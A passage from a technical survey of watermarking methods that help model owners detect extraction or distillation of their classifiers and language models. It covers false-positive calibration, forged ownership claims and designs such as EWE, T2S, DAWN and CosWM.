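The exact sum treats 100 triggers as 100 separate pieces of evidence, but they may all share the same pattern and expected answer. Jia and colleagues give the example of a horizontal line near the top of a handwritten 1, which makes it look like a 7. An innocent model that reads one of these digits as a 7 will probably read most of them that way, so adding more of them would only strengthen the apparent evidence that the model is a copy.

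Yang and colleagues discard any trigger on which an unmarked model already gives the chosen answer, so that model is guaranteed to match none of the remaining triggers. An owner who does this should therefore measure the chance rate on other independent models.

When the test uses text, watermarked prompts from the owner can cause a false positive. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) gave watermarked prompts to a model that had never trained on watermarked text. The average p-value should have been about 0.5, but it was below 10⁻³⁰, even though they counted each combination of tokens only once. A model tends to repeat phrases from its prompt, and here those phrases carried the watermark. When the researchers also ignored any context that appeared in the prompt, the average rose to 0.42.

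This correction does not work for every kind of mark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) reports a p-value of 10⁻⁶ for a model that is not a copy under the WaterMax scheme, compared with 0.93 under an ordinary green list. WaterMax generates several candidate texts and keeps the one with the strongest mark. In the texts it keeps, the likeliest next words tend to be green already, so any model with similar next-word probabilities will favour them too.

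Even a correctly calibrated test produces many false accusations if an owner uses it widely. At 95 percent confidence, the test clears 95 percent of innocent models. Suppose it also recognises 80 percent of copies, and an owner screens 1,000 models, of which 10 are copies. The owner will accuse about 50 innocent developers and 8 thieves, so roughly six in every seven accusations will be false. The confidence level is therefore not the probability that an accused developer is guilty.

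A standard of 1 in 1,000 would reduce the false accusations to about one. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), a paper on image generators, caps the risk of a false accusation at one in a million, so even one would be unlikely in a screening of this size. An owner could also retest the flagged models at a stricter level with new triggers. The new triggers should use a different pattern, because a model that responded wrongly to the old pattern would probably do so again.

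Running several tests on one suspect model also raises the chance of a false match. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by fixing the number of tests in advance and multiplying the smallest p-value by that number. The mark is a 64-bit message, and an independent model gets each bit right half the time. To keep the false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000, an owner who runs one test needs 45 correct bits, while an owner who runs four needs 47 in at least one of them. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar correction when an investigator compares a student model with several possible teachers and then tests only the closest match.

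### False ownership claims

The discussion so far assumes that the owner is honest. Adi and colleagues' published commitment stops a dishonest accuser from inventing triggers after seeing a finished model, but Liu and colleagues show that an accuser can still cheat by preparing evidence in advance.

The accuser trains a model for the same task as the future target, then slightly alters the pixels of ordinary pictures until that model gives them wrong labels the accuser has chosen. Such altered pictures, called adversarial examples, often cause errors in other models trained for the same task. The accuser strengthens this effect by optimising the pictures against several independent models at once, then commits to them. When a competitor later releases a model, that model gives many of the same wrong answers, and the accuser holds an older, valid commitment.

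On CIFAR-10, independent models matched 94.3 percent of false triggers presented as an Adi-style watermark, against an average-based threshold of 29 percent. They matched 69.3 percent of false triggers presented as an entangled watermark, against a threshold of 32.9 percent. The attack also worked on Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service, which matched 68.4 percent of the Adi-style triggers, against a threshold of 42.4 percent. Preparing the CIFAR-10 triggers took about 14 minutes, plus 18 minutes to train each of ten helper models. But the accuser needed data similar to the target's training data, which would be harder to obtain for a model trained on rare or private records.

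The most practical remedy is for a neutral judge to run the triggers on independent models it has trained. Triggers that fool every model will fool these too, and the judge can reject the claim. An accuser who can bring many disputes might learn enough about the judge's models to design triggers that don't fool them, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting disputes or charging for them.

This remedy depends on prior registration. An accuser who can build triggers after seeing the suspect model can make ones that fool that model and no others. The judge's models would then score low on those triggers and appear to confirm the claim. Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a registered timestamp when they wrote.

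The judge could choose the triggers instead. This prevents the accuser from tampering with them, but every owner must then involve the judge before releasing a model. This approach cannot work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries. Customers could sign their queries to prove that nobody altered them, but an accuser could recruit a customer to submit altered ones.

Developers can also make their models more resistant by training on adversarial examples. In Liu and colleagues' test, this reduced false matches from 94.3 to 32.5 percent, still above the 29 percent threshold, and lowered accuracy on the real task from 86.3 to 83.1 percent.

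*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to fingerprints, which identify a model by features it already has. Some fingerprint tests measure how similarly two models respond. An accuser can register unusually easy pictures, which any competent model will classify confidently in the same way. On a dataset of dog breeds, this reduced the measured distance between independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies.

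Their remedy is to compare the suspect model's responses with a signature registered in advance, so that general similarity is no longer enough. It stopped all the false claims in their experiments and produced no false positives. However, trigger-set watermarks already specify their answers in advance, and Liu and colleagues still made successful false claims with them. A judge of watermark claims would therefore still need independent models as controls.

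Shao and colleagues also rely on a trusted verifier who registers models and tests suspects, but note that the legal rules for such a role are not yet mature. *iSeal* (2025) separates the judge from the registration authority and warns that the accused may learn some of the secret inputs during testing and share them with others, who can train their models to stop responding to them. An owner who expects more than one dispute should keep some of these inputs in reserve.

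### What a positive result establishes

A valid positive result is strong evidence that the suspect model learned from the watermarked model's outputs. *Watermark Basins* argues that an independent model cannot come to depend on a secret key, so any dependence must have come from the marked text. For a classifier, a high trigger score could also mean that someone copied the weights.

The test does not identify who collected the outputs. A developer may have bought a dataset without knowing its origin, and Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who used ChatGPT for their tasks and unintentionally introduced its text into training data. A p-value also cannot determine whether the training was unlawful. *LiteGuard* (2026) recommends treating a positive result as preliminary evidence, to be followed by more queries, other kinds of evidence and, if necessary, a decision by a third party.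 Account records could help at that stage by connecting the developer to the original queries.

A suspect model may still be a copy even if the test finds no watermark. The watermark may be too weak to detect with the number of queries the owner made, or the owner may have tested the wrong subject. A student model that learned only mathematics from the teacher model might show no trace of the watermark when the owner asks it about medicine.

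## Training a surviving watermark into a classifier

After choosing the test, the owner needs a watermark strong enough that a surrogate will fail it. A thief mostly sends ordinary inputs, so the watermark can survive only if it leaves some trace in the victim's answers to them. The founding design for classifiers is Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE), by Jia and colleagues. Its central idea is entanglement, which means making the model process triggers and ordinary inputs with the same internal features. Later designs keep this idea but change the triggers or how the owner trains the model on them.

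### Entangled Watermark Embedding

Jia and colleagues first examined how a network stores an ordinary watermark. They trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 32 neurons, to read handwritten digits but mislabel any digit with a white square in the corner. Digits with the square activated different neurons from ordinary digits, and fewer of them, probably because a square is easier to recognise than a digit. In effect, the network had split into two models, and a thief who sends it ordinary digits copies the model that reads them but not the one that holds the watermark. Their method, EWE, discourages this split during training.

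The owner first chooses a source class and a target class, then adds the trigger to pictures from the source class and trains the model to assign them to the target class. For example, the model might learn to classify a 3 with a white square as a 5. The classes should differ enough that an unmarked model would almost never confuse them, but classes that look alike are easier to entangle. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes, pairs with more similar average pictures gave stronger marks without reducing accuracy. On Speech Commands, a set of recorded words, similarity made no clear difference. Jia and colleagues tried all 90 possible pairs on each of three datasets and found that some left a weaker mark in the surrogate, so an owner would benefit from trying several. The source pictures can also come from another dataset, such as handwritten digits for a classifier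 of clothing.

Next the owner decides where in the picture to put the trigger. The owner computes the gradient of the loss described below, which gives a map of how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect entanglement. The owner then slides the trigger's shape across this map, adds up the values underneath it, and places the trigger where the total is largest. Optionally, the owner can then adjust the pixels further, alternating between changes that make an unmarked model less likely to choose the target class and changes that make entanglement easier.

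To measure entanglement, Jia and colleagues use the soft nearest neighbor loss, or SNNL. At each layer, the network turns an input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The owner takes N such points, some from trigger pictures and the rest from ordinary pictures of the target class, and calculates

SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log(Sᵢ / Aᵢ)

For each point i, Sᵢ is the sum of exp(−d²/T) over the other points in the same group, where d is the distance from i. Aᵢ is the same sum over all the other points in both groups. Close points contribute much more than distant ones, and the temperature T sets how quickly a point's contribution falls with distance. If the groups form separate clusters, nearly all the points close to i belong to its own group, so Sᵢ/Aᵢ is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. The loss rises as the groups mix.

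Four points on a line, with T = 1, show the effect. If the trigger pictures sit at 0 and 1 and the target-class pictures at 4 and 5, the SNNL is about 0.0002. If the trigger pictures sit at 0 and 2 and the target-class pictures at 1 and 3, the groups alternate and the SNNL is about 3.4.

The owner wants a high SNNL, so it enters the total loss with a minus sign:

L = L_CE − κ × (sum of the SNNL over all layers)

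L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error. Training minimizes L, which favors correct answers and well-mixed groups. Mixing these two groups does not conflict with the owner's chosen answer, since the model should put both in the target class. But the model must still distinguish ordinary source pictures from target pictures, which makes the mixing difficult. The weight κ sets the balance between classification accuracy and mixing. In Jia and colleagues' calibration, a κ of around 10 gave a watermark success rate of about 40 percent with nearly normal accuracy. Much larger values brought the success rate close to 100 percent but made the model considerably less accurate.

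The model trains on r batches of ordinary data with κ set to 0, so that only classification error counts. It then trains on one batch that mixes trigger pictures with ordinary target-class pictures, with κ above 0, and the cycle repeats. On Fashion MNIST, extraction could remove the watermark if r was above 3, and accuracy dropped sharply if r was below 1. Because of the extra batches, the model trains on 1.5 to 2 times as much data as it otherwise would.

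### What survived, and where entanglement is harder

Jia and colleagues tested the design, like the ordinary watermark, against a thief who has the victim's training inputs and architecture. The success rates below again exclude matches that an unmarked model would also make, and the figures after ± show the variation between runs.

| Data and type of network | Ordinary mark in surrogate (%) | EWE in surrogate (%) | Victim's accuracy lost by using EWE instead of an ordinary mark (points) |
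|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, convolutional | 0.31 | 65.68 ± 10.89 | 0.12 |
| Fashion MNIST, convolutional | 8.96 | 58.10 ± 12.95 | 0.17 |
| Speech Commands, recurrent | 3.55 | 41.65 ± 22.39 | 0.61 |
| Fashion MNIST, residual | 5.68 | 24.63 ± 17.99 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 8.31 | 21.55 ± 9.76 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 7.83 | 18.74 ± 12.30 | 0.41 |

EWE beat the ordinary mark in every row. It lowered accuracy by 0.81 points on average, but most of that comes from the residual network for clothing, and the other five average about 0.3. The variation between runs is a more serious problem for an owner, who will usually train and release only one model. On CIFAR-10, a run that fell below the average by the ± margin would leave a mark of about 6 percent, which is very hard to detect. An owner would have to extract a practice copy of the finished model to find out whether its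 mark survives.

The CIFAR-10 figure is low mainly because the owner could hardly embed the watermark in the victim model, rather than because extraction removed it. The victim gave the chosen answer to only 25.74 percent of triggers, and the surrogate kept nearly three quarters of that rate. On MNIST, the victim's rate was 99.9 percent, and the surrogate kept about two thirds of it.

In the two Fashion MNIST rows, both victims learned the mark well, at 87.83 percent for the convolutional network and 94.24 percent for the residual one, but the convolutional surrogate kept about two thirds of it and the residual surrogate only about a quarter. A residual network has shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers directly to its output. A handwritten 1 with a white square shares almost no features with a 9, and the shortcuts carry those differences forward, so the early layers cannot easily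 blend the two. If the owner forces them together with a large κ, the network may misclassify ordinary pictures of both classes. For residual networks, Jia and colleagues therefore took the trigger pictures from a different dataset, which harms accuracy less. Entanglement still worked in deep convolutional networks without shortcuts, so depth alone does not explain the difficulty.

Tasks with many classes are also harder to watermark. Jia and colleagues suspect this is because the network has to arrange more clusters in the same space, which makes it difficult to bring two of them together. They left scaling to complex tasks as an open problem.

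### Triggers made from ordinary classes

A white square is foreign to the task, and EWE has to counteract that during training. *MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) instead builds triggers from the task's own data. The owner picks two source classes, such as automobile and aeroplane, combines a picture from each, and labels the result as a third class, such as bird. By default the owner crops one picture and pastes it onto the other, but blending the pixels or interleaving strips of the two pictures also works. A thief's queries will include plenty of automobiles and aeroplanes, though not these composites, and the surrogate has to learn the features of both classes.

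The training combines several aims:

- The model should classify ordinary pictures correctly.
- It should label the composites as birds.
- Its output for a composite should also resemble its outputs for automobiles and aeroplanes, so that the mark stays within the range of answers that a thief collects.
- Automobiles and aeroplanes combined in any other way should keep one of their true labels, which makes the secret recipe harder to discover by trial and error.

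Some of these aims conflict. A composite cannot be wholly a bird and also look like an automobile and an aeroplane. An output such as bird 0.4, automobile 0.3 and aeroplane 0.3 (invented figures) would be a compromise. Fixed weights did not balance the aims well, so Lv and colleagues use an algorithm that recalculates the weights during training.

Lv and colleagues assume that the thief sees soft labels. On CIFAR-10, between 84.40 and 97.93 percent of triggers still worked in the surrogate, depending on the extraction method. The rate was 72.78 percent for a news classifier and 68.27 percent for a speech classifier. It averaged 83.93 percent for a face recogniser with 1,283 identities, which suggests that a watermark made from ordinary material can survive extraction even when the model has many classes. EWE's experiments had assumed that the thief knows the victim's architecture. When Lv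 and colleagues paired victims and surrogates from three architectures on CIFAR-10, the rate still averaged 66.72 percent across all combinations, and the lowest was 54.95 percent.

### A whole crafted class

EWE and MEA-Defender both alter pictures and give the altered versions a new label. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, argue that this creates a weakness because the model has to learn a boundary between the original and altered pictures. They argue that a thief who disturbs such boundaries in a trained surrogate can remove the watermark without knowing the trigger. They also found that MEA-Defender reduced the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.55 to 85.93 percent.

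Their remedy is to add an invented class made up of unaltered pictures. For CIFAR-10, the owner takes 150 pictures from ten classes of CIFAR-100 that do not occur in CIFAR-10 and gives them all the same label. The pictures belong to no single natural category, so an unmarked model should spread them across its classes. The owner has to check this, because pictures very unlike the model's usual inputs can produce a high rate of false positives. The same method works for other kinds of data. For a classifier of encyclopedia entries, a language model wrote 300 texts in the style of the entries but on other subjects.

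The owner first trains the model on the ordinary and crafted data together, then fine-tunes it with two additional terms in the loss. One term increases entanglement by reducing the angle, at each layer, between the model's average internal representation of the crafted pictures and its average for the ordinary pictures. Xiao and colleagues justify this term with a measure of entanglement taken at the layer where the two kinds of data are least alike. The measure is 0 if the averages are at right angles there and 1 if they point the same way. In tests of several older kinds of mark, survival dropped sharply when the measure was below 0.3.

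The other term keeps the crafted pictures close together in the model's internal features. Extraction distorts these features most along the directions in which ordinary data vary most, so the owner penalises differences between crafted pictures along those directions. If the surrogate shifts the pictures, they should at least move together.

Xiao and colleagues tested each term separately on CIFAR-10:

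| Fine-tuning | Victim's accuracy (%) | Triggers that work in the surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 93.70 | 57.33 |
| EWE's SNNL instead | 90.13 | 73.33 |
| Entanglement term only | 93.31 | 92.00 |
| Closeness term only | 93.40 | 68.67 |
| Both terms | 93.26 | 91.33 |

The crafted class survives fairly well without any fine-tuning, and the entanglement term accounts for most of the improvement. The closeness term does not raise the success rate further, but is meant to keep the crafted pictures recognisable as a group if the thief later attacks the mark. After such an attack, many of them may move together to a second class, which the owner can also count.

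Xiao and colleagues' main measure adds the share of crafted pictures that a model assigns to the chosen class to the share it assigns to the second class. By that measure, the CIFAR-10 surrogate scored 94.00 percent and an unmarked model scored 12.00 percent. Counting two classes gives a model that was not stolen two ways to match, so the owner must name the second class in advance and measure the chance rate for the pair. The owner can name the second class in advance because Xiao and colleagues predict it from the geometry of the model's features.

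When only the chosen class is counted, the watermark's survival rate in surrogates ranged from 82.67 to 93.12 percent across five datasets of pictures, text and speech. The thief had 5 percent of the original training data and filled out the queries with material from other sources, none of which came from the classes in the watermark. The victim model lost less than 0.4 points of accuracy on four of the datasets and 2.7 points on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs.

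### Rehearsing the theft

These designs encourage overlap between the mark and the task, and the owner finds out afterwards whether the overlap was enough. *T2S* (short for "tuning to survive"; Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a theft during training and adjusts the victim model according to the result. SSW, a design from 2023, also trained a practice surrogate but used it to improve the triggers, which T2S keeps fixed.

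The owner starts with a victim model, with weights θ_T, that carries an ordinary watermark, and a practice surrogate, with weights θ_S, that carries none. Training then repeats three steps.

1. The practice surrogate takes one step towards the victim's answers on a batch of ordinary pictures, as a real surrogate would: θ_S ← θ_S − λ ∂L_KD/∂θ_S. L_KD measures the difference between the two models' answers, and λ is the size of the step.
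2. The owner sends triggers to the practice surrogate and calculates its error, L_WM. The error is low if it gives the chosen answers.
3. The victim takes a step that reduces this error while staying accurate on ordinary pictures: θ_T ← θ_T − μ(∂L_WM/∂θ_T + α ∂L_utility/∂θ_T). L_utility is the victim's error on its real task, μ is the size of the step, and a larger α gives more priority to accuracy.

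The third step is possible because the practice surrogate's weights depend on the victim's answers. The owner can therefore write

∂L_WM/∂θ_T = ∂L_WM/∂θ_S × ∂θ_S/∂θ_T

The last factor describes how the practice surrogate would have turned out if the victim had answered the ordinary pictures slightly differently. Training therefore searches directly for small changes to ordinary answers that make a copy learn the mark. The first step already contains a derivative, and differentiating it again takes a lot of memory.

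On CIFAR-10, the owner learned a pattern characteristic of trucks, added it to 500 pictures, and trained the model to label them as frogs. Mei and colleagues then attacked the marked models with Knockoff, a standard extraction method that queries the victim with existing pictures. The thief had the victim's training pictures and used the victim's architecture.

| Data | Victim's accuracy, unmarked and marked (%) | Triggers that work in surrogate, soft labels (%) | Triggers that work in surrogate, hard labels (%) |
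|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.05, 89.54 | 99.87 | 97.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.28, 70.02 | 95.42 | 68.68 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50.15, 50.01 | 93.93 | 90.40 |

Unmarked models matched fewer than 1 percent of the triggers. The best evidence that rehearsal causes the survival is that without it, only 3.73 percent of the same triggers worked in the CIFAR-10 surrogate. Rehearsal also helped marks with other triggers survive. The share of triggers that worked rose from 52.33 to 94.47 percent for pictures from outside the task, and from 31.30 to 99.73 percent for combinations of two ordinary classes, as in MEA-Defender.

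The practice surrogate had the victim's architecture and training data, so the mark might not have survived theft by someone using a different architecture or different data. Changing the query pictures had almost no effect on survival. Using a transformer, a very different kind of network, as the surrogate reduced survival on CIFAR-10 to 80.53 percent, but that surrogate was only 70.81 percent accurate. The choice of classes had a larger effect in the worst case. Survival averaged 99.27 percent across all class pairs but fell to 78 percent when cat pictures were relabelled as dogs.

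A watermark is less likely to survive if the thief also has the true labels. Mei and colleagues trained a compact network on both the victim's soft labels and the true labels, and watermark survival on CIFAR-10 fell to 73.87 percent, with large differences between runs. They attribute the fall to the true labels, although the change of architecture may have contributed. A thief with true labels depends less on the victim, but has already borne some of the expense that extraction is supposed to avoid.

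A thief with no real pictures may be easier to catch. When Mei and colleagues extracted the CIFAR-10 model with 20 million computer-generated pictures, even an ordinary watermark survived at 84.80 percent. Generated pictures do not have to look like ordinary ones, so some may be close enough to the triggers for the thief's model to copy the odd answers. Ordinary watermarks therefore fail most reliably when the thief's queries resemble the model's normal inputs.

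### Two more designs, and the trouble with comparing them

DeepTracer, by Yang and colleagues, extends MEA-Defender. They argue that cropping and pasting two pictures loses many of their features, so they shrink four pictures from four classes and tile them into one. The classes are chosen to represent the whole range of the task. During training, an extra loss term draws pictures with the same label together. The owner also trains a practice surrogate and keeps the 2,000 triggers on which it gives the chosen answer most confidently. This selection raised survival on CIFAR-10 from 94.61 to 98.75 percent.

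A tiled or pasted picture looks strange, so the operator of a suspect model may recognise it and refuse to answer. *ComMark* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a trigger made by lightly compressing the whole picture, much as JPEG does, which removes fine detail that people hardly notice. Ordinary JPEG files are compressed in much the same way, so an owner would need to check that customers' pictures do not set off the watermark by accident.

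Both designs faced Knockoff on CIFAR-10:

| Design | Trigger | Victim's accuracy, unmarked and marked (%) | Thief sees | Surrogate's accuracy (%) | Triggers that work in surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTracer | four small pictures in one | 85.31, 85.59 | soft labels | 75.87 | 98.75 |
| DeepTracer | four small pictures in one | 85.31, 85.59 | hard labels | 67.01 | 74.70 |
| ComMark | lightly compressed picture | 89.79, 88.12 | soft labels | 72.32 | 98.93 |
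| ComMark | lightly compressed picture | 89.79, 88.12 | hard labels | 53.80 | 94.45 |

These surrogates are much less accurate than their victims, and a high success rate in an inaccurate copy proves little. On a traffic-sign dataset, a surrogate of a ComMark model matched 100 percent of triggers but classified only 4.69 percent of ordinary signs correctly. A model that gave the target class for nearly every picture would also match every trigger, but a thief could not sell it. DeepTracer's 100 percent success rate on CIFAR-100 has a milder form of this problem, because its surrogates were 31 to 34 percent accurate, compared with 50.72 percent for the victim.

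Figures from different papers are even less comparable. Several teams have tested EWE on CIFAR-10, with these results:

| Test by | Triggers that work in victim (%) | Triggers that work in surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 25.74 | 18.74 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 99.88 | 99.65 |
| Mei and colleagues | 100 | 15.00 with soft labels, 0.60 with hard |
| Yang and colleagues (DeepTracer) | 19.44 | 13.02 with soft labels, 4.67 with hard |

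Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that EWE survives extraction almost perfectly, while Mei and colleagues' suggest that it fails. Part of the difference arises because Jia and colleagues subtract the matches that an unmarked model would make, and Xiao and colleagues do not, although their unmarked models matched 17.53 percent of the triggers. The rest presumably comes from differences in the networks, the number of triggers, the training settings and the thief's queries. In the DeepTracer experiments, another extraction method produced a surrogate that matched 79.75 percent of EWE's triggers, four times as many as the victim model did. A surrogate is unlikely to inherit a mark much stronger than the original, so this one probably just tended to predict the target class.

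MEA-Defender's results on CIFAR-100 differ even more. Under Knockoff with soft labels, its watermark had a survival rate of 0 percent in the DeepTracer experiments and 99.27 percent in the ComMark experiments by Yang and colleagues. DeepTracer and ComMark have the same lead author.

Researchers who test older designs next to their own may also tune their own more carefully. Comparisons are more reliable when one team changes a single part of its own design. The clearest are T2S with and without rehearsal, and the crafted class with and without the entanglement term. They support the view that an owner can make a watermark survive extraction by training for it, but they do not show which design is best.

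### The owner's choice

The owner first considers how much retraining each design requires. EWE needs a full training run on up to twice the usual data. The owner can add Lv and colleagues' watermark to a finished model, but it survives better if it is included from the start. The crafted class adds very little data, about 0.3 percent for CIFAR-10, and requires a round of fine-tuning after normal training.

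T2S has to start from a trained model, because training failed to converge when Mei and colleagues began the rehearsal with untrained networks. The rehearsal took three passes through the CIFAR-10 data. On one graphics card, each pass took 425 seconds and used 4.9 gigabytes of memory, or 137 seconds and 17.6 gigabytes with larger batches. These requirements are modest for a network of this size, but the memory needed would become a serious obstacle for a much larger one. Mei and colleagues consider the method best suited to models of moderate size, such as those that run on cameras or medical devices.

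The watermark lowers accuracy for every customer, whether or not anyone steals the model. A loss of half a point may be acceptable in a photo-sorting service but not in a medical one. The settings κ in EWE and α in T2S let the owner trade accuracy against watermark strength, but the results depend on the dataset, so the owner has to try several values and extract a practice copy for each.

A stronger watermark lets an owner test ownership with far fewer triggers. If independent models match 10 percent of triggers, an owner who accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of a false accusation can send 10 triggers and require 6 matches. A surrogate that gives the chosen answer to 97.56 percent of triggers would almost always reach 6. For the 18.74 percent surrogate in the earlier example, the owner would need about 400 triggers to meet the same standard.

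Several of these marks survive much better when the API returns soft labels, which also make extraction cheaper. For an owner who returns only hard labels, the hard-label results are the relevant ones, and there T2S dropped to 68.68 percent on CIFAR-100 and DeepTracer to 74.70 percent on CIFAR-10. All these marks also have to be in place before the model goes on sale, because a surrogate copied from an earlier, unmarked version won't contain one.

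## Putting the watermark in the answers an API returns

An owner whose model is already on sale can add a watermark without changing the model, by altering some of the answers its API returns. A thief who trains a surrogate on those answers also trains it on the watermark. In contrast, a watermark trained into the victim model reaches the surrogate only if enough of it appears in ordinary answers. Honest customers also receive altered answers, because the API can't distinguish them from thieves.

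### Wrong answers to a few queries

DAWN, by Szyller and colleagues, is a program that runs between the model and its customers. It uses a keyed hash to determine whether to answer each query wrongly and, if so, which wrong answer to return. The hash combines the query with a secret key to produce 256 bits that look random to anyone without the key.

DAWN reads the first 128 bits as a number and changes the answer if that number is below r × 2¹²⁸, where r is the share of answers the owner wants to change. The other 128 bits determine how it shuffles the highest class probabilities. For example, (cat 0.81, dog 0.12, fox 0.07) might become (cat 0.07, dog 0.81, fox 0.12). An API that returns only hard labels would then answer "dog".

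The hash of a given picture never changes, so a thief who sends it again, even from another account, gets the same wrong answer. But changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. A thief could therefore send ten nearly identical pictures of a cat and, if one came back as a dog, throw them all out. To counter this, Szyller and colleagues suggest hashing a rough description of the picture, which records only whether each feature in a middle layer of the victim model is above or below its median. In their test on slightly altered handwritten digits, a thief who discarded every digit with inconsistent answers would still have kept about 85 percent of the triggers. Their extraction experiments hashed the pictures themselves, so they don't show whether hashing the description affects the watermark's survival.

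DAWN also records which of each customer's queries got a changed answer, and these queries and answers become that customer's trigger set. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to each set on a time-stamped public board, and updates it as the customer sends more queries. To test a suspect model, a judge sends it one customer's triggers. If the model gives more than half of the wrong answers that customer received, the judge concludes that it is a copy trained on that customer's queries.

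If the owner changes 0.5 percent of answers and a thief sends 100,000 queries, the thief collects about 100,000 × 0.005 = 500 trigger inputs. At a chance rate of one in ten, an independent model would match the changed answers on about 50 of them, or fewer if it mostly gives the right answers. The judge requires more than 250 matches, and an independent model has less than a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of reaching that by luck.

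Honest customers get the watermark's wrong answers at the same rate. Someone who sends 1,000 queries gets about five, and a model with 94.7 percent accuracy drops to about 94.2 percent.

The owner could change far fewer answers. Szyller and colleagues consider an API with a million customers, where the owner may have to test a suspect model against every customer's trigger set. To keep the overall risk of a false match below 1 in 2⁶⁴, a ten-class model needs 109 triggers per customer and a 256-class model needs 27. If a thief sends 100,000 queries, the owner would change 0.109 percent of the answers for the ten-class model and 0.027 percent for the 256-class model.

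The extra triggers in the example help against a thief who splits the queries among several accounts. Four accounts with 25,000 queries each would collect about 125 triggers apiece, still above 109, but five accounts would collect only about 100 each.

In six extraction experiments, the surrogates gave the chosen wrong answer to between 71 and 100 percent of their triggers. In three of the six, the thief saw only hard labels. The rates are high because a large network can memorise individual exceptions. For the same reason, the owner can test a suspect only with the queries the thief sent, or slightly noisy versions of them. Testing the triggers of 100,000 customers, at 27 per customer, takes 2.7 million queries, which Szyller and colleagues estimate at seven hours on one graphics card. That is practical for a judge with free access to the suspect model, but an owner using a rival's paid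 API would probably need account records to narrow the list of customers first.

*DynaMarks* (Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues, 2022) objects that deliberate errors can be unacceptable in applications such as malware detection and cancer diagnosis. DAWN's consistency also makes the errors harder for honest customers to catch, because a doctor who doubts a result and resubmits the scan gets the same wrong answer.

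### Small shifts in soft labels

An owner who returns soft labels can alter the probabilities without changing the top class. DynaMarks does this whenever the victim model's top class has a probability above 0.9. It subtracts a random amount between 0.01 and 0.19 from that class and adds it to another. The top class keeps at least 0.71 and no other class can exceed 0.29, so the top class stays the same.

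A secret table makes some classes more likely than others to receive the subtracted amount. In the experiments, each top class had one favoured recipient, twice as likely as any other. The subtracted amounts average 0.10, of which the favoured class receives about 0.018 and each other class about 0.009. This regular shift is the watermark. A thief who sends each query many times and averages the answers removes the randomness but makes the watermark clearer.

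The owner then checks whether a suspect's probabilities are closer to the altered answers or to the original ones. Chakraborty and colleagues divide the distance from the originals by the distance from the altered answers and count a score above 1 as a match. All their surrogates scored above 1. The evidence about false accusations is thin, because they trained only one independent model for each of three datasets, and these scored 0.19, 0.54 and 0.58. Since DynaMarks makes answers less confident, an independent model that was less confident than the victim might score higher.

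Some thieves query several companies' models and average the answers, which can produce a better surrogate than copying one model. Averaging also dilutes a trigger-set watermark. If one model labels a picture of a truck as a frog and three others label it correctly, truck still gets the highest average probability. *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation* (Charette, Chu and colleagues, 2022) presents CosWM, a watermark designed for this case that hides a cosine wave in the probabilities a model returns.

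The owner picks a target class, a frequency f and a secret list of random numbers, one for each pixel. Multiplying each pixel by its number and adding up the results gives a single value p for the picture. The owner then changes the target class's probability from q to

q′ = (q + ε(1 + cos(f × p))) / (1 + 2ε)

and adjusts the other classes so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Among pictures with the same q, the altered probability rises and falls regularly as p increases, and ε sets the size of the wave. With ε = 0.05 and q = 0.7, it moves between 0.636 and 0.727.

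If the thief averages this model with three unmarked ones, the wave's swing shrinks to a quarter of its size, from 0.091 to 0.023. The wave survives because the other models have no opposing wave at the same frequency. To find it, the owner sends pictures to the suspect model and measures how strongly the target probability varies with p at frequency f, compared with other frequencies. Charette and colleagues could reliably detect the mark with 100 usable answers when the thief had copied one model, and with 1,000 when the thief had averaged eight.

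An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared CosWM with DAWN by ranking 110 models, ten of them copies, by the strength of the suspected watermark. The two methods ranked the copies about equally well when the thief used one or two models, but CosWM did clearly better with four or eight. The owner needed a larger ε for the bigger groups, which reduced accuracy, though never by more than about 1 percent. Ranking models is easier than settling a real ownership dispute, where the owner may have only one suspect and must decide whether its score is high enough.

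Later evidence is less favourable. Karim and colleagues marked ten CIFAR-100 models with CosWM and trained students on the models' output probabilities. CosWM's detector found the watermark in nine of the ten marked models but in none of the students. Karim and colleagues caution that the result applies to their implementation and choice of queries. The students also learned from the true labels, which may have weakened the watermark signal.

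CosWM also requires retraining. Charette and colleagues could not limit the loss of accuracy from adding the wave to the victim's outputs after training, so they include it during training, which lets the model compensate for it.

Karim and colleagues' TwinMark hides a 64-bit message in averages over many answers. For classifiers, the owner adds a small secret pattern, which depends on the predicted class, to the logits (the raw scores from which a network calculates class probabilities). Every class carries the same message but with a different secret set of bits flipped, which Karim and colleagues call class multiplexing.

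To read the message, the owner averages the suspect model's scores for pictures of each class, undoes the reversals and combines the results. Combining them partly cancels errors that differ between classes and strengthens the message's signal. The reversals also increase the number of different measurements the owner can make. In the main experiment, each class provided 32 measurements, so 100 classes could provide up to 3,200 different ones. Without the reversals, the owner would measure the same 32 quantities 100 times.

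All ten students trained on the marked probabilities carried a detectable message, with about 11 percent of its bits wrong. These students started from the same initial weights as their teachers, which a thief would not have, but Karim and colleagues also detected the message in 19 of 20 students with other architectures. Marking lowered the teachers' accuracy by 1.3 points, partly because of a second mark in their internal features.

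In these experiments, Karim and colleagues trained the victim model with the watermark in place. When they instead added the pattern to the scores of a finished model, they detected it in only two of ten student models. At least for TwinMark, altering a finished model's answers worked less well than retraining the model.

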